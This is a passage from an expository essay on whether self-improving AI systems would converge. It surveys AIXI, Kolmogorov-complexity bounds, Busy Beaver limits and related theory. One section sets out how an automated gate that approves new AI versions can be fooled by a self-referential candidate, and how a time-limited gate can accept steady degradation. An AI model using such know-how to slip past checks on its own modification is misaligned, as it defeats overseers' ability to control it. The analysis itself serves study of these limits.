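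Hutter calls his predictions speculative. He restricts this one to worlds with competition, since a world with a single inhabitant or a tightly controlled society could develop differently. He also concedes that bacteria are very good at surviving and multiplying without being intelligent, which weakens the link between competition and intelligence.

In the same paper, however, Hutter expects virtual life to become much more diverse, because copying software and experimenting with the copies take almost no effort. He expects agents to run at different speeds and designers to create intelligences for particular economic niches, much as people now train for years to become specialists.

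The two predictions could both be right at different times. Hutter expects the effects of easy copying to appear long before any singularity, and the society of AIXIs only at the end. But the pressure to specialise would last as long as computing power was limited, because an agent that does one job cheaply can underbid an agent that uses part of its computing power to stay capable of everything. The prediction of diversity therefore seems more likely to hold for any society with finite resources.

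*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, leaves the question open. It describes one future with huge collectives of nearly identical agents and another with a "hyper-diverse" mixture of specialists and generalists in something like a market. It also mentions an advantage of being identical that Hutter's 2012 paper does not. Copies of one system can share what they learn directly, for instance by averaging the adjustments each would make to its weights, while systems with different designs have to communicate more slowly.

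A society of AIXIs also raises a technical problem, because its members could not consider the possibility that their neighbours were like themselves. AIXI considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory allows an agent to reason about other universal agents.

### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

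Hutter's 2003 exposition described AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters. The main objection, which he helped to write, is that the choice of universal Turing machine, on which every K(μ) depends, is a very important adjustable parameter.

In the toy example, suppose another universal machine has a one-bit program for R and needs three bits for L, while D still takes four. The environments and the agents are exactly as before, but R now has a weight of 1/2 and L a weight of 1/8. The scores become:

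| Agent | Original machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Left first, then adapts | 9/16 | 6/16 |
| Always left | 8/16 | 2/16 |
| Right first, then adapts | 7/16 | 10/16 |
| Random | 5.5/16 | 5.5/16 |
| Always right | 3/16 | 9/16 |

The agent that always presses right had the lowest score of the five, but with the new machine it beats the agent that had the highest. An AIXI that used the new machine would press right first. Program lengths on the two machines differ by at most two bits, which would be negligible in most uses of Kolmogorov complexity.

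Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the ranking can change almost without limit. Their proof uses an environment much like D. For any AIXI, there is a computable environment that gives no reward forever if an agent starts with the same action as that AIXI, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. Some universal machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Under that machine's weighting, the AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

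AIXI itself can also behave very badly if it uses an unlucky machine. For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter call this zero-reward state "hell". If AIXI's machine gives this environment 100 times the combined weight of all the normal ones, AIXI assigns a probability of 100/101 to ending up in hell if it deviates. It therefore expects at most 1/101 of the maximum reward from deviating, whereas following the policy gets it the normal reward in either case. So it follows the policy as long as it expects more than about 1% of the maximum reward from doing so.

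Experience does not correct the problem, because the two kinds of environment look identical until the agent deviates, and it never does. This is why the choice of machine matters much more for acting than for predicting. A predictor that starts with a bad machine sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it discovers its mistakes, and changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of what it did. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits and is stuck with a policy that gets a third of them right, when random guessing would get half right.

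They also show that a weaker claim for AIXI, that it is Pareto optimal, does not set it apart from other agents. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and an agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent dominates it. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but in the class of all computable environments every agent is, including one that does nothing. Suppose agent B dominates agent A. The two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. A does better than B in that environment, so B cannot dominate A. Every agent has some environments that happen to favour it, and Pareto optimality counts those environments as much as any others.

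Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Two self-improving systems could therefore each become as intelligent as possible by its own standard, yet be nearly the least intelligent possible by the other's.

### Looking for a natural machine

A possible reply is that the bad machines are contrived, because nobody would choose a computer with a built-in command to punish any agent that acts. If exactly one universal machine were natural, there would be one natural way to score agents and, apart from ties, one best way to behave.

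Markus Müller tried to find such a machine in 2010. He supposed that universal machines simulate one another at random, with short translation programs more likely than long ones, and looked for a set of probabilities over machines that this process would leave unchanged. The most natural machines would have had the highest probabilities at this fixed point, but no such set of probabilities exists.

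Another idea is to require short translators between the chosen machine and some ordinary one, but then someone has to choose the ordinary one. The requirement also excludes fewer machines than one might hope. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the machine that makes AIXI follow a given policy above a threshold of 1% needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but that description can be very short if the policy is "do nothing".

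Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), observe that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a code for writing down all the other machines. They think people could agree more easily on a natural code than on a natural machine, but they don't claim to have solved the problem. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions Legg and Hutter's suggestion to choose the machine with the fewest internal states. This rule is at least definite, but it is hard to see why an AI system's intelligence should depend on it.

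A little experimental evidence suggests that ordinary universal machines give sensible scores. Legg and Veness, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), turned the score into a practical test by sampling random programs from a simple universal machine and using them as environments. The test behaved as they expected on the first machine they tried, and small modifications to that machine made no qualitative difference. They describe this as a single data point. It suggests that people are unlikely to pick a terrible machine by accident, but small variations on one machine cannot show that the same agent would score best on very different machines.

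Some later work changes the agent instead of the machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a bad machine can stop AIXI from ever learning to act well, but notes that extra exploration helps. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random, according to its current weights, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. An AIXI that feared hell would then occasionally act as if there were no hell, and would learn whether there is one.

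Leike and Hutter had already discussed an exploring agent, BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. This is the nearest the theory comes to guaranteeing convergence in level. But the guarantee compares the agent only with the best that anyone could do from its current situation. An explorer may fall into a trap, a situation with very low rewards and no way out, and still satisfy the guarantee by doing as well as possible there. Two explorers could therefore both satisfy it while only one is in a trap. BayesExp also has to take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous, which a system that cared about surviving would probably refuse to do.

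As of 2026, this difficulty remains. Genewein and colleagues still treat AIXI as the best-understood upper limit on machine intelligence, but they concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest that training systems on as much data as possible from sources that people find interesting might solve the problem. If that works, what the systems come to have in common will depend on their shared data, not on the mathematics of AIXI.

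### No last computable agent

If everyone agrees on a machine, AIXI sets a definite upper limit on intelligence, but any system that someone could build is computable, and AIXI is not. Leike and Hutter show that computable agents can come as close to the limit as one likes. A big enough table could store what AIXI would do in every situation for the first thousand or million cycles, and later rewards would hardly affect the score. But no computable agent reaches the limit, so for every computable agent there is a slightly better one, and there is no best computable agent for self-improving systems to become.

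*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) rules out a small and elegant program that, given enough time and data, could learn to predict any sequence a computable predictor can learn. This matters for agents because any agent must make predictions. In the paper, a predictor sees a sequence one bit at a time and guesses the next bit. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It may use as much time and memory as it needs.

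The proof begins by constructing a sequence in which a given predictor gets every bit wrong. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses. For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards guesses that the last bit will repeat. Its first guess is 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. Continuing this way gives 101010…. The same construction works against any computable predictor.

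The sequence is also about as simple as the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each guess. If c is the length of the code that does the flipping,

K(sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c.

To learn every sequence up to a complexity of n, a predictor must have a complexity of at least about n. For example, a predictor with a complexity of 1,000 bits fails on some sequence with a complexity of about 1,000 bits or less. Legg notes that the argument extends to agents that act for rewards, since they must predict the results of their actions. A computable agent that could learn more would have to be more complex, and there would always be another computable agent that could learn more still.

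This rules out a final program but not a final architecture. Legg also describes a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n and is itself only slightly more complex than n. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and follows one that agrees with the sequence so far. To determine how long to wait for them, it must contain h, the number of those programs that produce output forever. A predictor for a larger n works the same way and differs only in the values of n and h. A series of such predictors would keep one design while its code grew without limit, and nearly all the growth would be in h, which no general procedure can calculate.

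However, the sequences that require complex predictors are extraordinarily slow to compute. If some program produces the nth bit of a sequence within 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n, then a small predictor can learn the sequence, and the same predictor works for all such sequences. Most things that an AI system would need to predict are presumably in this class. But the small predictor is far too slow to use. After seeing 100 bits, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in all. A real system would need shortcuts, which would make its predictor more complex.

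Legg also proved that in any consistent formal system of mathematics, for any complexity above some threshold, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity. He estimates the threshold at around 1,000 bits. A self-improving system might build a predictor this powerful, but it could not prove that it had done so.

### AIXItl

Limits on program length and running time make the problem finite. Hutter's 2003 exposition includes a computable relative of AIXI, called AIXItl, where t is a limit on time per cycle and l a limit on program length. Before it starts, AIXItl searches through all mathematical proofs up to a chosen length. It keeps each program of at most l bits for which it finds a proof that the program never overrates itself, meaning that it never promises more future reward than its advice would bring on average. Then, in every cycle, it does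 the following:

1. It runs all the programs it has kept, for at most t steps each.
2. Each program proposes an action and states how much reward it expects. A program that runs out of time counts as expecting zero.
3. AIXItl takes the action with the highest stated reward.

Without the proofs, a bad program could be selected every time by predicting the maximum reward. With them, AIXItl can always predict at least as much reward as any single program that passed the check, and it can achieve what it predicts. Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as intelligent, in this sense, as any such program within the limits. The theorem does not cover a program that recommends excellent actions but has no short proof that it never overestimates its reward.

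AIXItl can exceed the time limit t, so it is not the best agent within the limits t and l. Each cycle can take about 2ˡ × t steps. If l is 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ times the limit for the programs it is compared with, and the initial search for proofs takes even longer. Hutter says that an agent at least as intelligent as all others with the same time limit may not exist.

If length is limited as well as time, only finitely many programs qualify, so at least one of them must have the highest Legg-Hutter score. This is the most plausible unique end point in the theory, but it depends on much the same conditions as Yampolskiy's smallest program. Even if systems met those conditions, a faster computer could change which program scores highest.

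AIXItl could perhaps serve as a common architecture, since its own code is short and different limits only change a few numbers in it. But *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) argues that such variants exist, and a self-improving system would have no reason to stop at AIXItl if it could find something better.

### Problems with no fastest program

Even a system with only one problem to solve may have no final program. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. Weisstein, in *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem*, describes a yes-or-no problem for which any program that takes time T can be replaced by one that takes time on the order of the logarithm of T. The faster program can be replaced in the same way. If one program takes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on some large input, a better one might take about 2,300, ignoring constant factors.

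The improvements can continue forever because each new program only has to be faster on all but finitely many inputs, as the blog Computational Complexity (2005) says in stating the theorem. The number of exceptions can grow with each improvement. The running time on any particular input cannot shrink forever, but there are always larger inputs on which a further program is faster.

A system that kept trying to speed up its solution to such a problem would never reach a fixed point, and it would have trouble finding the next improvement. Hutter notes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) that the faster programs get larger and that no program can compute the whole series of them. Two systems could each make many improvements and stop at different places in the series.

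Blum built his problems for the proof, so they might never come up in practice. *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (Hutter, 2000) also gets around the theorem by considering only programs that come with a proof that they are correct. It describes a program that searches for such proofs while it runs and switches to the program with the best guaranteed running time. On large enough inputs, this program takes at most about five times as long as any program whose correctness and speed can be proved.

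This gives some support to the weakest step in Yampolskiy's argument, that systems optimizing for speed will end up with short code. Hutter's program consists of a fixed search routine and a description of the problem. Starting from the shortest description therefore gives a program that is among the shortest that provably solve the problem and, for large inputs, is nearly as fast as possible.

But the search takes so long before it produces a benefit that nobody could use the program in practice. The result also allows many different programs within a factor of five of one another. It does not apply to a task with a fixed range of inputs, such as recognising the prime numbers below a million, where the long table is still faster than the short formula.

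## Whether a program can keep improving without outside information

A program that improves itself in isolation has only its own code to work from. In 2008 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney argued that such a program gains almost no information, no matter how often it rewrites itself.

In Mahoney's model, which Yampolskiy summarises, a program P₁ outputs a program P₂, which outputs P₃, and so on for ever. Each program does better than the last at a fixed numerical goal. The question is how much the programs' Kolmogorov complexity can grow over the sequence.

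It can't grow much, because anyone who has P₁ and the number n can rebuild Pₙ. They run P₁, run the program it outputs, and carry on until they reach Pₙ. A full description of Pₙ therefore needs only P₁, the number n and a short instruction to keep going. If c is the length of that instruction,

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + 2 log₂ n + c.

The factor of 2 is needed because the description must also show where the number n ends, for instance by writing each digit twice. Suppose P₁ has a complexity of 1,000,000 bits and the instruction takes 500 bits. One million has 20 binary digits, so the millionth program has a complexity of at most about 1,000,540 bits. After 10³⁰ rewrites, the limit is only about 1,000,700 bits.

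A program can become more complex without outside information. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, from the email thread that contains McCabe (2008), Peter de Blanc describes a machine that builds copies of itself, each with a model number one higher than the last. All its descendants are different, and only finitely many machines are as simple as the first, so some descendant must be more complex, but only because its model number is longer.

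The bound assumes that the program receives no input and uses no random numbers. Thomas McCabe's reply to de Blanc cites the more general rule that a program's output can be at most as complex as the program and its input combined, plus a small constant. A system that reads a terabyte of data could therefore gain up to eight trillion bits of complexity. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which Mahoney excludes such cases by defining recursive self-improvement as using only the information a system had at the start. That definition rules out machine learning, human education and evolution, so the bound applies to very few systems that anyone is likely to build.

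The bound does matter for an isolated system, though. A commenter on *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that if someone tosses a coin in secret, no AI can design a successor that knows how the coin landed. Two isolated systems with different seeds could come to agree about mathematics by reasoning, but they could agree only by luck about contingent facts that neither seed contained.

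### More ability from the same information

Complexity does limit ability in one respect. Legg's theorem shows that only complex predictors can learn every complex sequence, so an isolated program that starts with a million bits can never learn every sequence with a complexity of two million bits. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a similar limit for the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this for every program up to a size much larger than its own.

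Yudkowsky objects when people reverse this reasoning and conclude that a program must become more complex to become more able. Adding random bits would raise its complexity without improving its mathematics. Most programs are also far below the limit set by their complexity. Yudkowsky would be astonished if a Turing machine with 500 internal states could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50, so an isolated program has a great deal of room to improve before its complexity holds it back.

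Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. The 39-character expression and the long table of answers both recognise prime numbers below a million. A program of fewer than 100 characters can use the expression to write out the whole table, so the table contains almost no more information than the expression. But if each answer may take at most ten divisions, the expression can confirm only the 34 primes below 144, because larger primes need more divisions. The table can still confirm all 78,498 primes below a million, because looking up an answer requires no division.

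The commenter on the coin toss makes the same point about AlphaZero, a program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself. It has nearly the same complexity after one game as after 10²⁰ games, since the source code differs only in the number of games to play, but anyone who wants a strong opponent today would choose the version that has played 10²⁰. McCabe uses hardware as an example. A billion PCs have little more complexity than one PC, but they can do far more work.

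Mahoney's bound therefore limits what an isolated system can know about the world and what it could do with unlimited time, but it hardly limits what the system can do in a short time.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility proof

Yampolskiy also tries to prove something stronger than Mahoney did, that no program can intentionally produce a more capable one. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Let R be a self-improving program that cannot solve some problem X.
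2. Suppose R changes its own code and can then solve X.
3. The change was something R did, so it could count as part of R's method for solving X.
4. R could therefore solve X all along, which contradicts the first step.

The proof uses "cannot solve X" in two senses. The first is that R, as it stands, does not produce a solution within some limit on time and memory. The second is that nothing R ever does, including building other programs, leads to a solution. Step 4 does not follow under the first sense. The program that tests primes by division cannot confirm within ten divisions that 999,983 is prime. But if it uses tens of millions of divisions to build the table, its successor can answer in one lookup, and this does not contradict the original program's failure within ten divisions.

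With the broader meaning, the argument is valid but nearly empty, because it shows only that R will never reach what it can never reach. People who call a program incapable rarely mean this. If they mean only that the program cannot do something yet, the argument fails, because the same reasoning would imply that a student who cannot yet do calculus could never learn it.

In Yampolskiy's informal version, an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be as capable as the new one. Yudkowsky parodies this idea by saying that Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist. The ability to produce a system that can solve a problem has some value, but if producing it takes a century, it is little use to someone who needs the solution this year.

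### Problems beyond every program

A program cannot solve some problems, however long it runs. *A computability argument against superintelligence* (Wiedermann, 2012) describes an infinite hierarchy of cognitive systems, in which each level can solve problems that the levels below cannot. Yampolskiy reports that Wiedermann places the upper bound on human-level intelligence at a class of problems called Σ₂, which are questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some checkable condition holds?" One example is whether a program has any input on which it runs for ever. Here x is the input and y is the number of steps, and a computer can check whether the program is still running after y steps.

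No ordinary program can answer all such questions. Wiedermann reaches this class by assuming that a cognitive system can interact with its surroundings and change over time in ways that no single fixed program generates. The difficulty of some problems in the class grows faster than any computable function, so even exponential growth in computing power would not solve them. Wiedermann concludes that machines will solve the same problems people can, but faster and more reliably, because solving problems higher in the hierarchy would require information that nothing can compute.

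The conclusion about superintelligence doesn't follow from the mathematics. Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as superhuman ability across virtually all tasks of human interest. A system could meet that definition by being much faster and more reliable at ordinary computable tasks, without solving any problem that is impossible for people in principle.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves a limit on what a system can gain by rewriting itself. The system may consult some source of answers and may rewrite anything, including its memory, its tests and the part that does the rewriting. If a program with access to the same source could carry out every rewrite, then any yes-or-no task that the self-improving system decides can also be decided by a fixed program with that access. The proof is that the fixed program can simulate all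 the rewrites in turn.

If a system has no uncomputable source of information, C(A) is the class of all computable tasks, and no amount of self-revision will let it solve the halting problem in general. Training data do not change this, because any finite set of data could have been written into the program from the start. Open-ended access to a source that answered uncomputable questions would enlarge the class, even if the program stayed the same.

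Lu's theorem concerns exact answers on every possible input, with no limit on time or memory. Lu says explicitly that it places no ceiling on practical improvement. For example, a system that decides some task slowly could store the answers for inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and so answer more and more questions immediately. It could keep improving this way forever while staying in the class it started in.

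One of Lu's experiments measured a gain of this kind. A learner had to discover a rule with 12 unknown yes-or-no settings by asking a teacher 12 questions. It was scored along the way on the share of inputs it was likely to face for which it already knew the answer with certainty. After the common inputs changed, a questioning strategy that revised itself averaged 50%, compared with 9% for a fixed one. A simple greedy strategy did slightly better, at 53%, in about a ninth of the computing time. With all three strategies, the learner knew the complete rule after the twelfth question, so revision affected how quickly it gained knowledge but not what it knew at the end.

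Lu's result also implies a weak convergence in level of intelligence. Any two systems that can run arbitrary programs and have the same outside sources can in principle decide the same tasks, though this was already true of the seeds before they improved.

### Testing whether a change is an improvement

A self-improving system also has to recognise improvements. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study systems in which an automatic gate, such as a set of tests or an AI reviewer, accepts or rejects each proposed new version. They ask whether a gate could accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

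They use the simplest possible measure of quality, in which a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program scores 0, and consider a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. A standard theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code like this. The gate is wrong either way, because it accepts the candidate only if the candidate scores 0, and rejects it only if the candidate scores 1 and would have been an improvement.

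The theorem applies when the gate is a program that always reaches a decision and a candidate can be any program, including one that contains a copy of the gate. It still applies if the gate makes random choices, as long as the gate must be right at least two thirds of the time on every candidate. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

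It also concerns guarantees that hold for every possible candidate, so a gate can still work well on the candidates it is given. A gate that accepts only changes with a correct proof of improvement will never accept a bad one but will miss infinitely many good ones.

A perfect gate is possible if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed time limit and the gate considers a fixed number of candidates, because the gate can then run them all. The trick candidate fails because it has to run the gate, which takes longer than the time limit.

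The price is that the gate now measures something slightly different. Moser and colleagues show how far the two measures can drift apart with a series of programs that each gain one fast answer and lose one correct answer. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Score within the time limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
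| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every change, and the system ends up half as good as when it began, even though no candidate is trying to deceive the gate. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

A self-improving system stops changing when its gate, the test a proposed change must pass, accepts nothing more. The stopping point depends on the gate, so two systems that start from the same seed with different time limits could stop at different programs instead of converging.

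### Models trained on their own output

A language model can produce unlimited text, so it could in principle train its own successor. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that this alone is not self-improvement. A successor trained only to reproduce its predecessor's output can at best become a copy of it.

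A successor that copies a model imperfectly will differ from it, but nothing makes the difference an improvement. Suppose a model gives a certain rare answer 1% of the time, and its successor learns from 100 samples of its output. There is a 37% chance that the rare answer never appears in them. If it doesn't, a successor that merely copies the samples will never give that answer, and neither will any later generation. Researchers call this kind of decay model collapse.

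According to Zenil and colleagues, the missing element is a standard of correctness from outside the model's own output. Experiments or a program that checks proofs can supply this standard, so it need not come from people. This is consistent with AlphaZero's success, since the rules of Go determine who won regardless of the program's own evaluation. Outside data and an independent test are therefore separate requirements, and in a game or in mathematics a system can do without outside data.

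*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that most attempts at autonomous self-improvement level off quickly, and that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that stronger checks go with greater improvement. It ranks formal verifiers as the strongest check and a model's assessment of itself as the weakest.

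Zenil and colleagues also use a simple model of what happens when each generation mixes in some outside data, and it can be turned into an example of convergence. Suppose two models predict a coin that is really fair. One starts out believing that it lands heads 90% of the time, and the other 10%. In each generation, each model keeps a share 1 − α of its old belief and takes a share α from the data. The gap between them after t generations is

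80 points × (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₜ).

If α, the share of outside data, is always 0, the gap stays at 80 points. If α is always 0.1, the gap falls to 28 points after 10 generations and to about 1 after 40. The gap can still close if α shrinks toward 0, provided it shrinks slowly enough. For example, the gap approaches 0 if α is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in successive generations, but it never falls below 40 points if α is 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

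The models converge because they share an outside target, as the two compilers shared one source. They converge only in their predictions, since the calculation would be the same whatever their architectures.

Zenil and colleagues also tested a more ambitious idea, that language models are becoming approximations of the ideal predictor AIXI relies on, which is a weighted mixture of all computable predictors. A mixture that gives a simple method a tenth of its weight can never fall behind that method by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The researchers compared 26 models from five families with a method that only counts how often each digit has appeared so far. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the counting method. The median model was 36.5 bits behind, which means it had given the actual digits a probability about 100 billion times lower than the counting method had.

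None of the models had more than 35 billion parameters, so the leading systems could do better. Zenil and colleagues expect more from Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, which they describe as combining language models with symbolic methods. But training several families of models to predict text was not enough for them to match the ideal predictor.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), argues that people are already at the highest qualitative level of intelligence. He holds that just as a universal computer can run any program, people are "universal explainers" who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. An AI might think faster and have more working memory, but in his view it could not be a higher kind of mind. If he is right, all self-improving systems would in one sense have the same level of intelligence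 as each other and as people.

Part of this is well supported. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) makes a related argument from the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute exactly what a Turing machine can. But a person can follow a program's instructions by hand without understanding what the program does. Deutsch's claim about explanation goes further than the thesis, and the theory of computation does not settle whether it is true.

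The main reply is that speed and memory determine what anyone can achieve in practice. For example, a calculation of 10¹⁵ steps takes less than 12 days at a billion steps per second, but about 32 million years at one step per second. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) grants that people and a superintelligence may belong to the same class of machine given infinite time, but argues that in practice people will not understand some of its explanations.

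Deutsch can answer that people can use computers too, and so have the same extra speed. This answer works for getting results but less well for understanding them. Someone who read one line of a proof per second, 16 hours a day for 80 years, would get through about 1.7 billion lines. A proof with a trillion lines would take nearly 600 such lifetimes. Mathematicians often find a shorter explanation, but this isn't guaranteed.

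Deutsch may be right about what is possible in principle, but we could infer little from that about where self-improving systems end up. A measure that gives a schoolchild and a superintelligence the same score can't be used to compare two superintelligences. Deutsch also argues that knowledge can keep growing without limit, so he doesn't expect an end point.

### A supply of problems that never runs out

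The case for unlimited intelligence is easiest to make in mathematics. Yampolskiy observes that problems in pure mathematics have no maximum difficulty, even if the problems of daily life do. Finding successive values of the Busy Beaver function is a specific series of such problems.

Consider Turing machines that use only the symbols 0 and 1 and start on a tape full of zeros. A machine with n states has n rows in its table of rules. Some of these machines run for ever, and BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before it halts. This machine holds the record for two states:

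| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move right, halt |

The machine starts in state A, writes a 1 and moves right. In state B it writes another 1 and moves left to its first 1, then continues left. The next two steps each add a 1 at the left end, and the second sends the machine back to the right. On the sixth step it reads a 1 in state B and halts. No two-state machine that halts runs for more steps, so BB(2) = 6.

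The values for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that BB(5) = 47,176,870 and checked the proof by computer. In 2025 a contributor found a six-state machine which showed that BB(6) is larger than a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. The machine runs for more steps than that before halting.

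No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, it would solve the halting problem: run any n-state machine for BB(n) steps, and if it is still going, it will never stop. Mathematicians have to find the values by proof, and proofs need axioms. Any fixed set of axioms settles only finitely many values, provided that the axioms are consistent, that a program can list them and that they cover basic arithmetic. The argument goes as follows:

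1. Build a machine M that derives every consequence of the axioms, one after another, and halts if it finds a contradiction. Call its number of states m.
2. Suppose the axioms prove that BB(m) is some number N.
3. They also prove what M does in its first N steps, since that is a finite calculation. If the axioms are consistent, M is still running.
4. The axioms therefore prove that M never halts, which amounts to proving that they are consistent.
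5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. So they cannot settle BB(m), or BB(n) for any larger n.

For ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, Johannes Riebel described a suitable machine with 745 states in 2023, and others have since found smaller ones. Adding the axiom "ZFC is consistent" settles whether that machine halts, but there is then another machine whose halting the new set of axioms cannot settle. Every fixed set of axioms leaves some of these problems unsettled. To go further, a self-improving system would have to adopt new axioms that it could not prove from the old ones. Two systems could adopt different axioms and so differ in which values they can settle.

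In practice the limit probably comes much sooner. Yudkowsky guessed that even a civilisation with infinite space and time might never agree on a value beyond BB(15) or BB(20), and would surely never agree on BB(100).

A system's score can level off even if it never runs out of new problems to solve. Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, considers a series of systems that never lose an ability and face a fixed mix of tasks. Each system's score is the chance that it can solve a task drawn at random from the mix. The gains must shrink towards zero because the score never falls and can't exceed 100%. Suppose half of all tasks are of type 1, a quarter of type 2, an eighth of type 3 and so on, and each new version masters the next type. The scores are then 50%, 75%, 87.5% and so on. Each version solves harder problems than the last,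 but after ten versions the score can rise by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Whether intelligence has a maximum therefore depends partly on how it is measured. Majumdar's result also doesn't imply that different systems level off at the same score, because a system that never learned to solve type 1 problems could not score above 50%.

### AI's mathematical proofs in 2026

In 2026, AI went well beyond what humans had worked out on some very hard problems. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a formal version for the proof-checking program Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

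These results are good evidence that the best human mathematicians were not close to a ceiling. They also support the reply to Deutsch. A program that listed every possible proof would eventually have found these, but it would have taken longer than the stars will last. The AI systems needed no new facts about the world and no power that a laptop lacks in principle. They settled open problems by finding the proofs in a reasonable time.

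Every theorem that an AI system proves from fixed axioms is, by definition, provable from those axioms, so even a long run of successes could not show that the limit on what the axioms can prove had moved. These proofs are therefore not evidence that intelligence has no ceiling. They also do not show that a system can improve in isolation, because the models that produced them learned from a great deal of human mathematics.

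One of the proofs establishes a limit on fast methods for dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If the conjecture is true and those problems don't all have fast solutions, no self-improving system will ever find a fast method with a better guarantee for every network. Systems with different designs would share that limit, although some could still do better than others on the networks people actually use.

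## Levelling off in checkers, chess and Go

Checkers, chess and Go each have a mathematically exact limit on how well anyone can play. Because they are two-player games without luck or hidden information, every position is either a win for one side or a draw if neither player makes a mistake. No player, however intelligent, can get a better result than that against a perfect opponent.

To find the value of a position, a computer starts at the end of the game and works backwards. The player to move wins if at least one move leads to a position the opponent loses, and loses if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. Any other position is a draw. Game theorists call the resulting strategy minimax.

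Tic-tac-toe is a draw when both sides play perfectly, and Hutter uses it as an example of a world where intelligence cannot explode. Programs easily learn perfect play by playing against themselves, and after that a faster computer can only find equally good moves sooner. The game also has many perfect strategies. One perfect player may always open in the centre and another in a corner, so two programs can have the same ability without behaving alike or sharing code.

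### The proof that checkers is a draw

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw. The computation at the University of Alberta began in 1989, stopped in 1996 because the problem was still too hard, and resumed in 2001.

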